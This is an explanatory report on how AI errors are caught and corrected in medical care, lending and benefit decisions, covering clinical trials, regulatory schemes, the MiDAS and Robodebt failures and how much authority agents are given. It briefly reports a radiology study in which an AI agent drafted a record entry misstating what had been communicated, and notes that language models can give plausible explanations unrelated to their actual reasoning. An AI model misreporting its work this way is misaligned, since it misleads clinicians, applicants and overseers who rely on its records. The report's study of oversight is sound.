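Even an AI checker that misses half the errors can be worth using, because AI reviews cost so little. Those by Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of the three models, cost about 9 cents each on average. In the invented example of 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, an AI checker that costs 20 cents per output, catches 55% of errors and wrongly rejects 9% of correct outputs would flag 11 errors and 88 correct outputs. If a person then examined only those 99, at $3 each, and recognised every error among them, the company would spend about $500 in total to stop 11 errors, compared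 with $3,000 to stop 12 if people reviewed everything.

The calculation assumes that the person judges each flagged output well, but AI reviews do not always help people do that. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of the code they were checking. The developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase, and they saved no time.

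## What do AI errors cost in medical care, and which checks help?

In medicine, an error that a reviewer misses can injure someone, so regulators try to decide in advance how much control each product needs. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common approaches, published a scheme for grading medical software. The scheme grades software from category I (lowest risk) to category IV (highest risk), based on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software's output informs, drives or makes a decision.

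| Patient's condition | Informs the decision | Drives the decision | Makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

An output informs a decision if it gives the clinician one more thing to consider. It drives the decision if it steers what the clinician does next, for example by ranking treatments. Software makes the decision when its output leads directly to a diagnosis or treatment.

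One model can fall into several categories, depending on its use. Suppose a language model reading a patient's records misses that the patient takes a blood thinner. If it is listing creams for a doctor to consider for mild acne (category I), the error hardly matters. If it is ranking painkillers for someone with rheumatoid arthritis (category II), the doctor may prescribe one that makes bleeding more likely. If it decides by itself whether a stroke patient gets a clot-dissolving drug (category IV), the error could cause a fatal brain bleed.

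The table grades software by its intended use. It does not account for how often the software is wrong, or for clinicians who use the output in ways that were not intended. If a busy doctor accepts every suggestion, the software in effect belongs in the right-hand column.

### The US position on decision support

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists four conditions that software advising clinicians must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines. It must support the clinician's judgement without replacing it, and it must let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

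Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for that review and automation bias grows under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests can therefore avoid oversight, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours cannot. Software that advises patients directly also counts as a device.

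Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software for recommending a single option when only one is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper suggests grading them partly by how independently they act, from giving information to acting without supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA paper does not change policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments.

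### How often could AI advice cause severe harm?

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist at Stanford for advice. They released it in December 2025 and expanded it in 2026. The results here come from the expanded version.

For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant the doctor should take the action, so an AI that left it out made an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less meant the doctor should not take it, so an AI that recommended it made an error of commission. Ratings further from the middle of the scale indicated worse possible harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

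One study focused on 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice contained at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

One case illustrates an error of commission. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving her drugs to dampen the reaction and then going ahead with the infusion at a slower rate.

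These rates describe what could happen if a doctor treated the AI's answer as complete and followed it, not how often patients were injured. The automatic grader also often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

Patients can also be harmed without AI advice. In Wu and colleagues' scoring, a doctor who does nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year.

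The large share of omissions is a problem for the FDA's fourth condition, because when the software omits a test, it gives the clinician no reasoning to review.

### AI as an adviser

In the most common arrangement, the clinician asks an AI for advice and then decides. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 American generalist doctors, who each wrote plans for six of the benchmark cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The order of the conditions varied between doctors.

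Doctors' plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but doctors with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. When doctors consulted GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to what they wrote themselves, the combined plans would have scored better than either the doctors or GPT-5.4.

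So the doctors and the AI missed different things, and the doctors' judgement mostly led them to leave out good advice. In the experiment on drafted messages, by contrast, doctors let through most of the AI's serious errors. Doctors may have done what was easiest in both experiments, which was to send the draft in one and to leave suggestions out of the plan in the other.

Other studies also find that doctors with AI do worse than the AI alone. In an older trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 74% on diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with access to it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians wrote 2,250 treatment plans. Their average score was 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with a tool that looked up references and 66 with an AI assistant.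 The assistant's own plans scored about 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it.

All of these studies scored written answers, so they can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner.

### AI as a check on the clinician

The clinician can also decide first and then have the AI look for mistakes. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that a trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and that both improved doctors' diagnoses.

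The best evidence on patients comes from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. AI Consult reads the notes as the clinician writes them and shows a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful. The clinician can ignore the alert.

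The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

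But experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same chain of clinics, had found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with a nearly identical tool.

Better plans may have made little difference because about 98% of patients had no treatment failure anyway. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice, fully following only 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts that experts examined and not following 23.2% at all. The experts rated 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

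A catch rate for this kind of check therefore has two parts: how often the AI notices the clinician's error, and how often the clinician then corrects it. If an AI noticed 80% of errors and clinicians corrected half of those, the check would stop 40%. (These two figures are invented.)

The language model used for the check cost about 4 cents per patient. If the check really prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, that is about $8 in model use per failure prevented, excluding software and training.

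The trial provides little evidence about rare harms. Six patients died and there were 27 hospital admissions, but independent reviewers found no link to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients. A newer model might produce better alerts than GPT-4o, though clinicians would still have to act on them.

Breast screening offers a version of the second check that is harder to overlook. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not anchor their initial judgments. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. This worked better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

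### AI that sorts cases by risk

A third arrangement uses AI to decide how much human attention each case gets. The largest trial of this approach, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with high scores.

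In earlier results, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Those results did not show whether screening would miss dangerous cancers if only one radiologist read most mammograms. To find out, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

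Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000). The difference could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers with AI. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of all cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

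The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Ordinary screening may have found many of the other additional cancers at the next round, in which case the AI found them earlier. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Sánchez notes that MASAI measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

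The MASAI trial applies the principle that review is more useful where an error is more likely. A radiologist still saw every mammogram, so the trial does not show that AI could safely read the low-risk ones alone. Other results suggest that AI can take over more of the reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about as many as two.

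Clinicians who use AI may lose some of their own skill. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, doctors become less able to catch the cases that the AI misses just as clinics come to depend on them to do so.

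### Utah's prescribing pilot

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

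A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Acne is a non-serious condition under the IMDRF table, so the system would be in category I while a physician approves each prescription and in category II once it decides by itself.

Acne and renewals suit such a pilot because a wrong decision usually does little harm. Acne is rarely urgent, the patient can see whether the treatment is working, and someone whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream. Isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, comes as a capsule, so a list of topical treatments excludes it. Some risk remains because doctors also advise against certain acne creams during pregnancy, and the rash may not be acne.

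When a prescription comes up for renewal, a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has already taken it. Refusing or delaying the renewal can also harm a patient who runs out of, for example, blood pressure tablets. The danger in renewing is that something has changed since the first prescription, such as the patient's kidney function or other drugs. A renewal system that doesn't check for such changes would make the kind of omission that dominated Wu's results.

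The first 100 or 500 patients can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If a harm affects a share *h* of patients, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

| True rate of the harm | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If none of the first 100 patients is harmed, Utah can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3%. After 500 patients without harm, that limit falls to about 0.6%, which would still allow up to about 60 in 10,000 patients to be harmed.

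To be confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the physician would need to check roughly 3,000 prescriptions and find no errors. With a weekly sample of 20 (an invented figure), that would take nearly three years.

The table also assumes that someone notices every case. If physicians spotted only a third of the wrong prescriptions, as they did with drafted messages, an error that affects one patient in 100 would have a 28% chance of being detected in the first stage, instead of 63%. A physician who approves a prescription also sees only the decision, so a skin reaction two weeks later will be missed unless the patient reports it or someone asks.

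The stages are therefore a reasonable test for frequent faults, such as a misread question on the intake form. They can't establish that the system is safe from rare ones, and the restriction to mild treatments provides most of the protection there. If Utah used the same 100 and 500 patients to test an AI that prescribes blood thinners, a fatal error in one patient in 1,000 would probably go unseen through both stages. (How to loosen checks in stages is a more general question than medicine.)

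### Why correcting a record does not undo a missed diagnosis

Errors that AI agents write directly into medical records are harder to undo than they look. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, had six AI models do radiology paperwork for invented patients. When ordinary access permissions were the only safeguard, the agents recorded at least one high-severity error in 19.4% of attempts, such as putting a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Fixed rules plus a second AI that checked each entry before it took effect reduced this to 13.2%.

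About two-thirds of the entries these safeguards stopped would have been harmless, though the agent could revise them and try again. Many cases included a document with a misleading statement. The agents opened it about as often when they went on to make an error as when they did not, so they had usually read the relevant information and misjudged it. Giving them more documents would probably not have helped.

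In one case, a scan unexpectedly showed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), and there was no record that anyone had told the patient's doctor. The agent drafted an entry that listed a different finding, from an X-ray the day before, as already communicated. A colleague reading it could easily have concluded that the doctor knew about the scan. One of the fixed rules blocked the entry because it cited a report from another examination.

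If the entry had gone through, someone could have corrected it later in a minute, but until then the patient might have had an untreated clot, which can kill within hours. Correcting the record prevents further decisions based on the error, but the disease has already had time to progress.

How much harm a later visit can undo depends on the disease. Someone with pneumonia who gets the wrong antibiotic may return after three days, still feverish, and recover fully on the right one. A slow-growing cancer missed by a radiologist may still be curable at the next screening, though the woman may need more extensive treatment. A stroke patient who returns the next day is too late for clot-dissolving drugs, and doctors can then offer only rehabilitation and treatment to prevent another stroke. The harm ranges from a few days of illness to permanent disability, although the same missing line in a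 medical record could cause all three outcomes.

A follow-up visit also helps only if the clinician reconsiders the diagnosis. If she reads "acid reflux" in the notes and renews the tablets, she repeats the error, so she needs to ask whether the patient has improved and what else could explain the symptoms. Some diseases, such as high blood pressure, usually cause no symptoms until they have done damage, so the clinic has to invite the patient back. Patients with a correct diagnosis need follow-up too. In the Kenyan trial, only 59 of the 285 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment.

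Doctors can make recovery from an error more likely by telling patients which symptoms they should return for, and how soon. This takes only a sentence or two, and it works even when nobody suspects an error. In Wu's benchmark, counselling and follow-up were among the actions that AI systems most often left out. Omitting them from a plan removes a later chance to discover its other errors.

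## What happens when AI errors affect credit or benefits?

A lender finds out that it wrongly approved a loan when the borrower stops paying, but it will probably never find out that it wrongly refused one, because it can't see whether the applicant would have repaid. Similarly, an audit can find money that a benefit agency should not have paid, but a wrong refusal may only come to light if the claimant complains.

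### Wrong refusals that nobody sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 800 of them would repay it. An AI scoring system approves 600 and refuses 400. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Refused | 230 | 170 | 400 |

The lender sees only the first row, where 30 of 600 loans went bad, an error rate of 5%. If the 230 rejected applicants who would have repaid also count as errors, the system was wrong in 260 of 1,000 decisions, or 26%.

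Some of those wrong decisions are unavoidable, since nobody can predict exactly who will repay. Others come from faults, such as an AI reading a monthly income of $4,200 as $420. The lender can't use its repayment records to tell the two apart, because it has none for the people it refused.

A stricter approval rule can lower a lender's measured error rate while making more of its decisions wrong. If the lender approves only 400 of 1,000 applicants and 8 of them default, its measured error rate falls from 5% to 2%. But it now refuses 408 people who would have repaid, so 416 of its 1,000 decisions are wrong.

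The lender may still prefer the stricter rule. If a default costs it $5,000 and a missed good loan costs it $500 in profit, the rule cuts its losses from $265,000 to $244,000. But the rule also wrongly refuses 178 more people. If each of them pays $300 extra for a loan elsewhere, they lose $53,400 in total, more than twice what the lender saves. A credit system's estimated expected loss therefore depends heavily on whose losses it includes.

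The missing outcomes also affect later models. Suppose the AI misreads every payslip from one payroll company, so the lender refuses everyone whose employer uses that company. When the lender trains its next model on its repayment records, those records include none of these people, so nothing in them shows that the refusals were wrong. A refusal can even create evidence that seems to justify it. Someone who takes a more expensive loan elsewhere and falls behind will have a default on her credit file, although she might have managed the cheaper loan.

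Lenders try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved, often using the records of similar people who got loans. It works badly when the lender approved few similar people. A more direct method is to approve a random sample of applicants the system would refuse. In the first example, about 8.5 of 20 such loans would default, and the lender would lose roughly $37,000 after counting profits on the rest. Smaller loans would reduce the loss, but a person's ability to repay $500 doesn't establish that they could repay $5,000.

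A lender can test for misread documents much more cheaply by having a clerk compare a sample of refused applications with the original payslips. This can find faults the lender can fix, though it won't show which applicants would have repaid.

### How people can challenge a decision

American lenders generally must tell an applicant their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must also give the specific main reasons for a refusal or explain how to get them. Telling the applicant that her score was too low isn't enough. If the lender used a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute any errors, and the credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate.

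A specific reason for a refusal can help the applicant catch an error. Someone who earns $4,200 a month and is told that her income is too low will suspect a mistake. If the notice says only "insufficient credit profile", she has nothing to check. The stated reason also has to be the actual reason for the refusal. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had not adequately tested its AI underwriting models for unfair outcomes and that some of its refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

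Many people who check their credit reports find errors. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 consumers went through their reports with expert help. About 26% identified a potentially important error, 21% got a report changed after disputing it, and 13% saw their credit score change. For about 5%, the change was large enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. Most people check their reports without expert help, if they check at all, so they probably find fewer errors.

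Appeals against refused benefits are rare but often succeed. The health research group KFF examined Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover for older and disabled Americans. In 2023, these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the decisions appealed.

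An insurer that counted only overturned refusals as errors would arrive at an error rate of 9.6%. The true rate could be far higher, since nobody re-examined most of the refusals. But 82% isn't a fair estimate either, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. (KFF's figures cover all refusals, whether or not the insurer used AI.)

Payment rules can make this problem worse. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in six states in January 2026, technology companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. A licensed clinician must review a request before a company can refuse it. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a wrongful refusal that nobody contests can look like a saving.

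Correcting an error can leave some of the harm unrepaired. An American applicant who follows every step could wait 30 days for the lender's refusal and another 30 for the credit bureau's investigation. The lender does not have to reopen its decision when the bureau corrects her file, so she then has to apply again, and interest rates may have risen by then.

Benefit agencies can usually pay what they owe in arrears, but this may not undo the harm caused by the delay. Suppose an agency wrongly stops a woman's unemployment payments of $400 a week, then pays her the missing $4,000 when she wins her appeal after ten weeks. If she lost her home in the meantime because she couldn't pay the rent, the back payment won't get it back, and the eviction may count against her when she next looks for somewhere to live.

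### MiDAS and Robodebt

Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt are the two best-documented failures of automated benefit decisions. Both are old, and both applied fixed rules to government records rather than using a language model. One rule, which both schemes used in some form, averaged a person's earnings over a period and wrongly treated the average as what the person had earned in each week or fortnight.

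Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits, but the averaging makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud. The system compared claims with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two did not match. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they were back at work. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

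The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its cases. It reported in 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings with some staff involvement. The two groups contained different cases, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference in error rates.

Australia's Robodebt scheme started as a pilot in 2015. Before then, officials had asked employers for pay records when tax data and benefit claims didn't match. Under Robodebt, the government asked recipients to explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier, and used their average income from the tax data if they didn't.

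| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | About A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, claimed from some 433,000 people |
| Time until the practice stopped | Nearly two years | More than four years |
| Money returned | About $21 million by August 2017 | About A$751 million |
| Later settlements | $20 million (2022) | A$112 million (2021) and A$475 million (agreed in 2025) |
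| Residue | Lost homes, bankruptcies and damaged credit | Years of distress, and suicides that families linked to the debts |

The time to discovery is hard to define in these cases. Many people knew at once that they did not owe the money, and Australian government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. But the agencies took years to accept that the system was at fault.

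Successful appeals did little to speed this up. In 2017, the Australian tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his decisions to the tribunal's higher level, where rulings were published. The people who had appealed no longer owed the money, but the government kept sending the same kind of demand to others, who had no way of knowing about the rulings. It stopped in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

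An organisation that treats each appeal as a separate dispute can repair many errors without reducing the rate at which it makes them. To reduce that rate, someone has to check whether the reason for one reversal applies to other decisions, and then reopen those decisions without waiting for complaints.

### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

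The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A credit agency can argue that it only calculates a score and decides nothing, while the bank can argue that a member of staff made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the data. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the agency would have no duty to explain the decision, and the bank would lack the information to explain it.

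The court did not set a percentage for how strongly a lender has to rely on the score. In the case before it, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Suppose a bank's clerks overrule 5 of every 1,000 refusals recommended on the basis of a score. The rate may be that low because the score is excellent, or because the clerks accept it without much thought, as automation bias would predict. The bank could find out by inserting a few misread incomes into applications and checking whether the clerks catch them.

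A second ruling, from February 2025, dealt with what the person should be told. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court decided that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help, but a complicated formula would not be enough. Such an explanation would reveal many factual errors, including the misread payslip.

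The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further than Article 22 because it covers any assessment of a borrower that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review the decision. Member states were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so it is too early to know how many people will use them.

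### Credit and benefits under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, and includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The classification depends on the use rather than the technology. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, which is not automatically high-risk, whereas one that assesses creditworthiness is. The paper advises providers to start by listing everything the agent does and everyone it affects.

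Article 6(3) can exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A tool that copies figures from payslips into a form might qualify, but it could turn $4,200 into $420, and the person making the assessment may never open the payslip. The risk therefore depends on whether anyone checks the tool's output against the original.

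A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so it cannot use the exemption. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's economic situation, so a credit-scoring system will hardly ever qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, simplified the registration but kept both duties.

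Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would have addressed some of what went wrong in Michigan, where the computer could generate accusations without any human involvement. They don't guarantee that the overseers will catch a given share of errors.

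In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that this approach suits agents poorly. The act assumes a system with clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk, they write, whereas companies use agents precisely so that people do not have to follow each step. The criticism seems strongest for agents that carry out long and varied tasks. A loan decision is an easier case, because a person can review it at the point where the lender approves or refuses the loan.

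None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to cover the uses in Annex III, including credit and benefits, from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed them. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

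The delay happened mainly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Until December 2027, if an AI system wrongly refuses someone in the EU a loan, that person has to rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

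### US bank supervision and SR 26-2

American bank regulators have long advised banks on how to control errors in their models, including credit-scoring models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011, with a shorter document known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends more rigorous checks for models that matter more to the business. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what happened later, which a lender can't do for people it refused.

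A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other kinds of AI. If a bank uses a language model to read payslips and a statistical model to score applicants, the guidance applies only to the statistical model, even though a misread income could decide the result. The guidance also recommends testing the quality of a model's inputs, so a careful bank would still catch some of these errors.

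In the same footnote, the regulators say they still expect banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems through their own risk management. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though the bank can still face action for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies announced that they would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

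Critics mostly accept that the old guidance did not suit language models, but object that nothing replaced it. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that under the old approach each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work on one process, each passes its output to the next, and SR 26-2 does not settle who is responsible if an early error spreads. In lending, for example, one agent might misread an applicant's income, a second might use that figure to calculate a debt ratio, and a third might draft a refusal letter that gives a clear but false reason.

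In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and his co-authors raise concerns about the lack of a common language. They argue that regulators already struggled to compare agents at different banks, and that the exclusion made this worse. They propose a standard profile of what each agent may do and how well it has performed. One example is a loan agent that checks an applicant's credit and income and fills in the application, but pauses for a person's approval before each change to the bank's systems.

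The opposing view is that the exclusion changes less than it seems to. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is moving too fast for a fixed framework and that banks' existing duties still apply. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also thinks examiners have tools they can use now. They are right about the law, since fair-lending rules and the duty to give reasons apply to any credit decision. But a duty to manage risk does not specify how many misread payslips a bank should look for, and without shared methods two banks could test the same system to very different standards.

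The gap matters more as banks use these systems for more important work. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the OCC expects banks may consider using generative AI and agents more for "material financial decisions". Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies that had left AI agents out of their guidance.

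The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners that covers generative AI and agents, including their use in credit decisions. (The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order.) The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, a basic agent that can start transactions might need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

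Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility and the effect on customers among the factors a bank may consider. The framework also distinguishes between a person who approves an output before it is used and a person who monitors the system and can step in. For loan refusals, monitoring is a much weaker check unless the monitor looks at refused applications, because a wrong refusal triggers no alert.

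The framework leaves the requirements for banks unchanged. A bank that lets a language model decide on loans still has to give each refused applicant the specific reasons. That may be difficult, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

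## How much authority do people give AI agents, and how do they supervise it?

People can give an AI agent more authority over some parts of a job than others. A bank, for example, can let an agent read payslips and calculate debt ratios without letting it refuse anyone a loan. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting.

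Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read her calendar but requires it to ask before sending invitations. The table adds details to that example and compares it with a hypothetical agent that pays a company's suppliers.

| Function | Calendar assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the calendar freely | Sees only a list that an employee gives it |
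| Analysing | Works out when everyone is free | None |
| Choosing | Suggests a time, and the user decides | None, because the employee has chosen whom to pay |
| Acting | Asks before sending each invitation | Sends the payments without asking |

The payment agent controls only one function, but an error in that function moves money. If the calendar assistant misreads a date, the user can still catch the mistake in the invitation before it goes out.

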